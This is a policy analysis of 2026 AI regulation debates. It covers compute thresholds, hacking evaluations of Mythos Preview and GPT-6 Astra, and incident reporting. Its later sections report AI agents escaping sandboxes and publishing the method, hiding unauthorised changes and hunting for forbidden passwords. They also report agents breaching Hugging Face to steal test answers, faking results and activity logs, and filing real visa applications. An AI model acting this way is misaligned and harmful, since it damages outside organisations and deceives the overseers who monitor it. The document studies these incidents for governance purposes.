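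Researchers disagree about how surprising this was. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. On that trend, a model this skilled would have arrived around November 2026. Anthropic's index of general capability rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where its researchers divided the data. But according to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the technologist Ramez Naam calculated that the model broke only Anthropic's own trend. By Naam's account, Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead, and the industry as a whole had not accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that analysis.

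### Astra and the threshold OpenAI had already written

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. Its highest level for hacking, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

OpenAI had some warning that its models were approaching the level below, called High. Their score on hacking competitions rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November, and the company said that upcoming models might reach High, as Particle News reported. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

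The next level came with much less notice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Experts had watched Astra find new flaws in a hardened browser and use them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

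Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best hacking model, varies widely between tests. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the models had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 percent, according to figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports smaller differences on many individual skills.

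| Test | Tester | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on Firefox flaws | Carlini and colleagues | Mythos Preview: 181 | Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts |
| Full control of patched open-source programs | Carlini and colleagues | Mythos Preview: 10 | Opus 4.6: 0 |
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | Anthropic | Mythos Preview: 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack | AISI | Mythos Preview: 22 steps | Opus 4.6: 16 steps |
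| Attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | OpenAI | Astra: 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5% |
| Attacks from known flaws (ExploitGym) | OpenAI | Astra: 42.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular | Astra: 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 85% |
| Evading detection | Irregular | Astra: 52% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 51% |

Irregular also reported that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, since the Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems. The two may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently. Both agree that Astra poses a serious risk to real systems, but whether it falls just above or just below the Critical threshold is less certain than OpenAI suggested in its announcement.

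### Which models came first

If "most advanced" means able to do what no other model can, new abilities appear first in the most advanced models by definition. The useful question is whether the models that lead in general ability also lead in dangerous abilities.

Mythos Preview is good evidence that new dangers can appear first, and without warning, in the most advanced models. It was Anthropic's most capable model overall, and Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train it to exploit software vulnerabilities. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Zhang and colleagues looked for the main patterns behind models' scores and found that only one rose clearly with compute, which also suggests that abilities tend to rise together.

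OpenAI soon caught up, announcing GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the 32-step attack, and it scored 71.4 percent on expert-level tasks against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4 percent. This fits the idea that watching the frontier gives early notice of what other developers will soon build, although the notice was very short.

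Wei and colleagues describe a similar sequence for a harmless ability. In one experiment, training models on tasks written as instructions improved their performance only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP, and it reduced the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Shortly afterwards, other researchers got the same ability from smaller models with a different design.

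This evidence is biased, though, because companies and governments test the newest and strongest models hardest, so they are more likely to discover a danger there even if an older model shares it. Opus 4.6 had already produced two working attacks on Firefox. Anthropic later found that its public models could also build attacks when it turned off their safeguards, though fewer than Mythos Preview. The ability to do this reliably first appeared in Mythos Preview.

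An existing model can also become more capable without being replaced by a new one. AISI found that models were still making progress at the largest computing budget it allowed for its simulated attacks. It later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. A regulator who examined each model only at its first release would have missed this improvement.

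Some harms did not begin at the frontier. Sexton lists discrimination, deepfakes, sexual images made without consent, and scams among the harms that people cause with less advanced AI. Most of these depend on a model being cheap and widely available, and a model can make a convincing fake picture without being the best in the world. The drug-discovery model MegaSyn was dangerous because of its specialised data and the goal researchers gave it. The claim that dangers appear first at the frontier is therefore most plausible where the obstacle is a difficult, general skill, as in hacking a well-protected system, and weak where the obstacle is cost, access or specialised data.

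More capable models do not always misbehave more. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

### Unknown dangers and known dangers that came early

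People already worried about AI-assisted hacking when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The surprise was how soon a model could do it reliably and how far its skill extended. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned because Mythos Preview could both exploit individual flaws and combine the results into a complete attack.

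The behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview comes closer to an unknown danger. Before Anthropic's staff began using the model widely in February 2026, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it would act against its developers' intentions. Over the following weeks the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. In other cases it searched for passwords it was not supposed to have, hid changes it had made without permission, or stopped everyone's evaluations when a researcher had asked it to stop one.

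Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first used them. The problems arose in long working sessions on networked computers, which its routine tests did not reproduce. Yet whenever the company tested the model's inclinations separately from its skills, every version seemed safer than Opus 4.6. The added danger came from the model's greater ability and from the wider access that staff gave it because they found it useful. Anthropic did not see equally severe misbehaviour in the final version.

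Whether this counts as unknown depends on how broadly one describes it. Writers on AI safety had warned for years that models might evade human control, and in those broad terms nothing that happened in 2026 was new. But no one can work out what to test from so broad a warning, so a more practical standard is whether someone could have written a suitable test in advance. Anthropic had a test for attacks on Firefox a month before it announced Mythos Preview, so that danger was known and came early. Anthropic added targeted tests for reckless behaviour only after the incidents, just as OpenAI built its own test after the Hugging Face breach.

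By that standard, the 2026 cases strongly support watching frontier models for dangers that people can name but whose timing they can't predict. The cases give only modest support to searching for dangers nobody has imagined, since the best example is an unfamiliar form of an old worry. The lack of such a danger so far is also weak evidence that none will appear, because people tend to fit surprising events into familiar categories afterward.

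A rule requiring hacking tests would have covered both Mythos Preview and Astra, which is a fair point for those who want laws to address only demonstrated hazards. But demonstrated hazards would have been a poor guide to when such a rule was needed, because in March 2026 the available evidence showed a model that almost never turned a flaw into a working attack. The rule would also have had to allow open-ended testing. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a standard set of hacking problems, so the company had to look for unknown flaws in real software to find out how much more the model could do.

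## Does training compute still pick out the most advanced models?

Even if new dangers appear first in the most capable models, a compute trigger will pick out those models only if they also used the most compute. They usually did when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, and developers who used more compute for it reliably got a stronger model. Since then, developers have found other ways to improve their models, several of which add little or nothing to the operations that count toward a legal threshold.

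### Large gains from a little extra training

The best-known of these is reasoning training, a form of post-training in which a model learns to work through many steps before it answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built from it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4o. A regulator who looked only at total training compute would see little difference between the two models.

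Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pre-training. But OpenAI has not published the figures, and o1 also gained from thinking longer when answering. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, allows a cleaner comparison because it improved within a single training run. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about one-fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

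The same change shows up across the industry. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Some of this gain from small amounts of reasoning training may have been a one-time effect. In 2025 the compute spent on reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, if it starts at 10 percent of pre-training compute, it will match pre-training within five months. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips. Total compute could then become a better guide again, as long as the law counts both stages, as the EU and California do. But Epoch AI warns that if reasoning training keeps producing such large gains at larger scales, a future model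 could far exceed the abilities a threshold was meant to catch while using a fraction of the compute.

### Compute that the count leaves out

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. Both models were tiny by current standards. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^27 FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's, although it could do nearly everything the teacher could.

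A full count of the compute behind a distilled model would include training the student, training the teacher and generating the teacher's examples. Epoch AI found that policies typically count only the student's training. New York's RAISE Act was an exception until legislators removed its distillation clause in March 2026.

Distillation is a smaller problem for the frontier-novelty rationale than for the hazard-proxy rationale. Because a student model learns by imitating a teacher model, a new ability should normally appear first in the teacher, which is above the threshold. But if a law's duties begin at release and the developer keeps the teacher for its own use, the student may be the first model with the new ability that anyone outside the company sees, and the law would not cover it.

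Regulators must also decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Generating this text for the phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as all of its pre-training, an unusually high share. The EU includes such compute in its total, but President Biden's order did not. Some contributions from other models are harder to express as a number of operations. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had other models build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Many developers also train separate reward models to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such graders for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but compute rules generally exclude the compute used to train and run them.

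Even if legislators added all of this to the total, it would still be a poor measure, because nobody knows how much each kind of operation adds to a model's abilities or how the different kinds interact. A simple sum gives an operation in reasoning training the same weight as one in pre-training, though the first may add many times more to the model's abilities. Epoch AI therefore doubts that updating the threshold will be enough. Lowering it would correct for better pre-training algorithms if they were the only change, but the mix of methods is changing too.

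### Computation at the time of use

A model can also do better after training if it works on a question for longer. Since a language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 2 × 10^16. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

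Tools have a similar effect. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on tests when it could use them. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to outside tools and databases, which makes it a far more capable programmer without any additional training. A compute threshold doesn't reflect either improvement. Benchmark scores share this weakness, since each describes a model with one set of tools and one budget. But a regulator can repeat a benchmark with better tools, while the training total is fixed once training ends.

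### Better data and better methods

The last way to weaken the link between training compute and capability is to get more from each operation. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tries to measure this for pre-training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 recipe and text needed about one forty-fourth of the compute that the 2019 ones did to reach the same score.

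Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than California's threshold, so the same factors may not apply to frontier models. The large share of the improvement that came from data still matters for regulation, because cleaning up the training text does not change the number of operations. A regulator who saw only the total could not tell that anything had improved.

Evidence about much larger models arrived on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pre-training loss since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers adopt loss as a shared measure of progress for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own curve and several objections, including that loss does not depend on reinforcement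 learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists some of the losses beside Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same as the next two | 130 |
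| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Comparing the two companies' losses would be meaningless because each company measures loss on its own code.

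Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model. A measure of pre-training alone would have shown almost no progress at OpenAI during those years.

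In 2026 pre-training began to improve quickly again. The evaluation organisation METR analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Scaling laws would lead one to expect the opposite. On the curve L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b), if compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the yearly fall in loss is roughly:

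yearly fall ≈ b × ln(g) × (L − L₀)

As the loss L approaches its floor L₀, it falls by less each year. To make loss fall seven times faster through compute alone, a developer would have to raise g, the factor by which compute grows each year, to the seventh power. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow 4^7-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year, which is impossible. Better methods or data would have to explain most of the speedup.

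If OpenAI's pre-training compute had previously been growing by only 30 percent a year, the new rate would require much less growth, about sixfold (1.3^7). In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research and a backlog of computing power together. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. The sharp bend may also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

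If models improve through greater training compute, new ones would cross the threshold as intended, but better methods would let them advance without crossing it. A regulator cannot distinguish these causes using loss figures alone, so it would also need to know each model's training compute.

Two broad indices of capability do not show the same sudden acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, describes a possible explanation from METR's researchers, who suggest that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, two models can look similar on short tasks and differ greatly when a user pays for more computation.

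Future gains may depend even less on large pre-training runs. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers fairly cheaply. This is a forecast, and reasoning training has so far worked best on strong pre-trained models. But if it came true, perhaps the most consequential new ability could arrive without a record-sized training run.

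### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to estimate it. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people outside the company had generally overestimated how much it used. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the totals include post-training.

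This is the strongest evidence yet against the premise that the models with the most compute are the first to do new things. The models McCandlish described fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. They also weaken the hope that total compute would again identify the most advanced models once developers had scaled up reasoning training. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithms research, even if training runs hardly grow.

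Anthropic was already campaigning for a lower threshold, so the statement supports its position. But that threshold would bring more of its own models under regulation, and McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively. A bigger limitation is that he did not say which models were below 10^26.

Whether a model used more than 10^26 operations in training matters most for Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill is the best example so far of a danger that appeared first at the frontier. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than that. If Mythos Preview did, the American threshold covered the model that mattered most, though it missed others that led in less dangerous ways. Otherwise, the threshold missed the kind of model that the frontier-novelty rationale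 is about.

Nesov earlier guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks most of them were probably below 10^26, which would make his guess for those models at least three times too high. Outside estimates based on prices and chip counts seem much less reliable than the cloud providers' records that Heim and Koessler had in mind, at least for a developer with unusually efficient methods.

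McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, according to IT之家. This claim is weaker, because the models in that incident belonged to OpenAI and McCandlish conceded that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's view that the breach did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. That threshold may refer to the harm done rather than to compute.

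### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has led the opposition. In October he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written and that contained the 10^25 FLOP threshold. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to a partial reproduction of his post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he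 added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarised his concern that large laboratories would gain an advantage over startups and independent developers because they could absorb compliance costs more easily.

Sacks and McCandlish can both be right about the numbers. A figure of 10^27 FLOP may well describe the largest training runs, but McCandlish was talking about most of one company's models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 100 times lower than 10^27, but only three times lower than the compute used for a Claude model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Sacks's comparison measures how far the threshold is from the models trained with the most compute. It shows that the threshold is far from the most advanced models only if the two groups are the same, and McCandlish's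 statement gives good reason to doubt that.

Sacks's claim about how many companies could be affected is better supported. Running at full speed, 5,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, would take about ten and a half weeks to perform 10^25 operations, and newer chips are much faster. A well-funded startup could therefore cross the threshold with a model that does nothing new.

Anthropic's proposal also complicates the earlier claim that a threshold for new dangers rises while a threshold for a known hazard falls. The threshold for new dangers rises only if the most advanced models are also the largest. If some developers reach the frontier with much less compute, the threshold has to track the smallest training run that can get there, and the compute used in that run can fall even as the largest runs keep growing.

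### How many models each threshold would cover

The best available forecast of how many models a compute threshold would cover is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025). They began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

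| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| One-tenth of the largest run to date | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

Under either fixed threshold, the number of new models grows every year, while under the frontier-relative threshold it stays about the same.

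A small agency could handle fifteen models a year, which makes the frontier-relative threshold attractive. But if the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks's figure suggests, a threshold of one-tenth would be 10^26 FLOP and would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The fraction would have to be about one thirty-third to include a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and one-hundredth would put the threshold at 10^25.

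Under the forecast's assumptions, lowering the threshold from one-tenth of the largest run to one-hundredth would roughly double the number of models covered, to about 30 a year. Kumar and Manning found that developers use between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total on models that are ten times larger. Since each of those models also needs ten times as much compute, each tenfold range of sizes contains about the same number of models. An agency that can read 15 safety reports can probably read 30, but testing 30 models in depth would be much harder.

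The true number is probably higher, because the data included only well-known, expensive or widely used models and missed many smaller ones. The number regulated in the EU could be lower, since some models never reach the European market, or higher if the rules also apply to companies that modify existing models. If other developers learn to train as efficiently as Anthropic, fewer models than forecast will pass 10^26, even though AI is advancing faster than expected.

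Counting compute more precisely would not remove the basic dilemma. Suppose three new models come out in the same month. The first was trained with 10^27 FLOP. The second is equally capable but needed only 4 × 10^25, thanks to excellent data and post-training. The third also used 4 × 10^25, but its developer followed methods from two years ago, and it can do nothing new. A threshold of 10^26 misses the second model, while a threshold of 10^25 includes the third. No compute threshold can separate these two models, because they used the same amount.

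### What compute can still tell apart

Defenders of compute do not need it to rank those three models correctly. Epoch AI lists compute's faults but still expects new abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. It suggests using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, without trying to predict exactly what they can do. For that purpose, compute only has to separate models that are far apart in size.

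How much more compute a model needs to be reliably ahead of another depends on how much efficiency varies between developers. A model trained with less compute overtakes a larger one only if better methods more than make up the difference. Heim and Koessler's upper estimate for the gain from improvements made after pre-training was twentyfold. A model with that gain could be trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and match one trained with 10^27 that lacked it. Nesov guesses that new pre-training methods in 2026 are worth another factor of three. With both advantages, about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to match a 10^27 FLOP model that had neither.

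These factors are uncertain, and they overstate the problem if the developer of the largest model also uses good methods, as it usually will. But they explain how compute can be nearly useless for ranking models between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and still be useful for models far below that range. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would have to be trained 10,000 times more efficiently to match one trained with 10^27, and nothing published in 2025 or 2026 suggests a gap that large between developers working at the same time. This comparison does not cover specialised models, such as those for biology.

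This reasoning favours a threshold near 10^25 over one at 10^26, provided that something else excludes the ordinary models that the lower threshold would cover. A condition on the developer's size can exclude many of them. In the example of the three models, if a startup had built the ordinary one, a revenue test like California's $500 million would exempt it and still cover an efficient model from a company like Anthropic. The test would also answer much of Sacks's objection, although a company with large sales and unremarkable models would remain covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a halfway step that would have a similar effect, which is to cover every model from a company that has trained at least one above 10^26. Either condition could exempt a small company that reaches the frontier first, unless the regulator can designate its model individually, as the EU can.

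With a threshold, a regulator also learns nothing about the models that fall below it. State officials had no way to know that advanced Claude models were falling below 10^26 until McCandlish chose to disclose it, and other developers have not said whether theirs do too. If large developers had to report the training compute of every general-purpose model they release, including those below the threshold, a regulator could check each year at what levels of compute new abilities had appeared. Developers already know these figures, so the main drawback for them would be the loss of secrecy, which a confidential register could limit.

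## Can tests and incident reports find new dangers without a trigger set in advance?

Training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, so a government might prefer to learn about new dangers more directly. It could rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful that the evaluators have specified, or on incident reports, which describe something that has already gone wrong. Defenders of the frontier-novelty rationale answer that nobody has yet written evaluations for the dangers that matter most.

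That answer is too broad. By 2026 developers and governments had several good tests of hacking skill, which picked up the advances in Mythos Preview and Astra. But skill is only part of the danger. OpenAI began to test for attacks on surrounding systems only after its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to a hacking test.

### What each signal can reveal, and when

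Before training begins, the only available measurements of a new model are its planned compute and spending, although test results from its predecessors give some idea of what to expect.

Developers can test intermediate versions of a model during training, but the results may understate the finished model's abilities, since post-training often adds some late. Incidents can also begin during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, in a training run on 8 May 2026 OpenAI unintentionally set an AI agent an impossible spreadsheet exercise, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and at about that time an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access. A duty to report such events could have warned a regulator more than six weeks before the breach.

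Internal use, when a developer's staff work with a model that the public can't yet buy, may be the most informative stage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Testers can also switch safeguards off to find out the most dangerous things a model can do. But outsiders learn about any of this only if the developer tells them or a victim notices.

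After release, independent researchers can repeat the developer's tests and try new ones, and users can report problems. But some models are never released. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a rule that took effect at release would not have applied to it.

| Stage | Training compute | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Incident reports |
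|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | An estimate | Only for earlier models | Only about earlier models |
| In training | A running total | Provisional results from unfinished versions | Misbehaviour during training, if the developer is watching |
| In internal use | The final total, unless training resumes | The developer's fullest tests, with safeguards off if necessary | Events during tests and staff use, known mainly to the developer |
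| Released | No new information | Independent tests, with new tools and methods | Reports from users, victims and researchers as well |

Internal use can reveal behaviour that is too rare to turn up in tests. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its working sessions, independently each time, the chance that it does so at least once in n sessions is:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

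If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, 300 test sessions have a 3 percent chance of showing it. The chance rises to 63 percent with 10,000 sessions of ordinary work, and to over 99.9 percent with 100,000. This may partly explain why Anthropic's staff recorded a few dozen incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview in the weeks after a 24-hour check. The calculation assumes that someone watches the sessions and recognises the behaviour. OpenAI's experience in May and June suggests that this is the harder part.

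### Rules that depend on a test result

A law that applied only to models that tests had shown to be dangerous would not require anyone to run those tests. Developers would then have a reason not to look for dangers, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem in reporting duties that depend on a company's own risk assessment. Unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

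To escape this circle, legislators have to use a criterion other than test results to decide which developers must test. Training compute is one such criterion, and research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, is another. The circularity is therefore a good argument for a trigger set in advance, but it gives no reason to choose compute.

A developer that has to test its models may still test for the wrong dangers. If a law listed biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, every developer could comply and still miss a danger that wasn't on the list. With a fixed list of tests, a compute trigger helps developers find known hazards in new models, but under the frontier-novelty rationale it is supposed to help them find new hazards too.

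An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 is an example of what such a list would miss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Filling in a form is not a dangerous capability, so no test for dangerous capabilities would have predicted this. Anthropic could learn of it only by examining what the model had done.

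### How far to trust a test result

Evaluations can understate a model's abilities because they limit its time, tools and computing power, as AISI's simulated attacks did. Developers can reduce the problem by removing restrictions, as OpenAI did in the July test when it switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. Arnold and Llerena cite a 2026 report by METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, METR asked a model to update a web application, and the model produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. Such cheating makes a model look better at the task than it is. Unless evaluators examine how the model got its result, they also miss the more useful finding that it will deceive the people who set the task.

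OpenAI's technical report contains direct evidence that models recognise tests. In May, an agent reasoned that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched the site for a missing file. In July, other agents recognised that they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

In these cases the models behaved worse because they recognised the test, and they left plenty of evidence. A greater danger for regulators is a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over. The July breach is not an example of this, but such a model would need the same ability to recognise a test. According to Mission Local, METR also found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. An outside evaluator therefore needs both the score and records that the model cannot alter.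 METR's and OpenAI's findings show that models cheat and recognise tests, but not how far test results understate the danger in general.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 26 June 2026, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use made the service fail on 4 July, and this time investigators discovered the takeover. OpenAI shut the service down, restricted access and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

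The next day agents found another way onto the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, using flaws in the company's software and passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online. They copied four private collections of code and some internal data. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board where they shared information, and that 700 joined the attack.

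Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. It connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and told the public the next day.

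The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing in August, quotes a Politico article saying that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques as the attack, but that the models found weaknesses much faster than any human. The models' conduct was less familiar than their skill, because they attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test, without any person telling them to.

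OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests and found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a badly configured test environment and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. Nobody had reported them before, which suggests that incident reports undercount such events when no one has a duty to search for them.

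OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate what its models had done. Under OpenAI's conditions, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

### Why California's law required no report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the danger is imminent, it must alert law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said at the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

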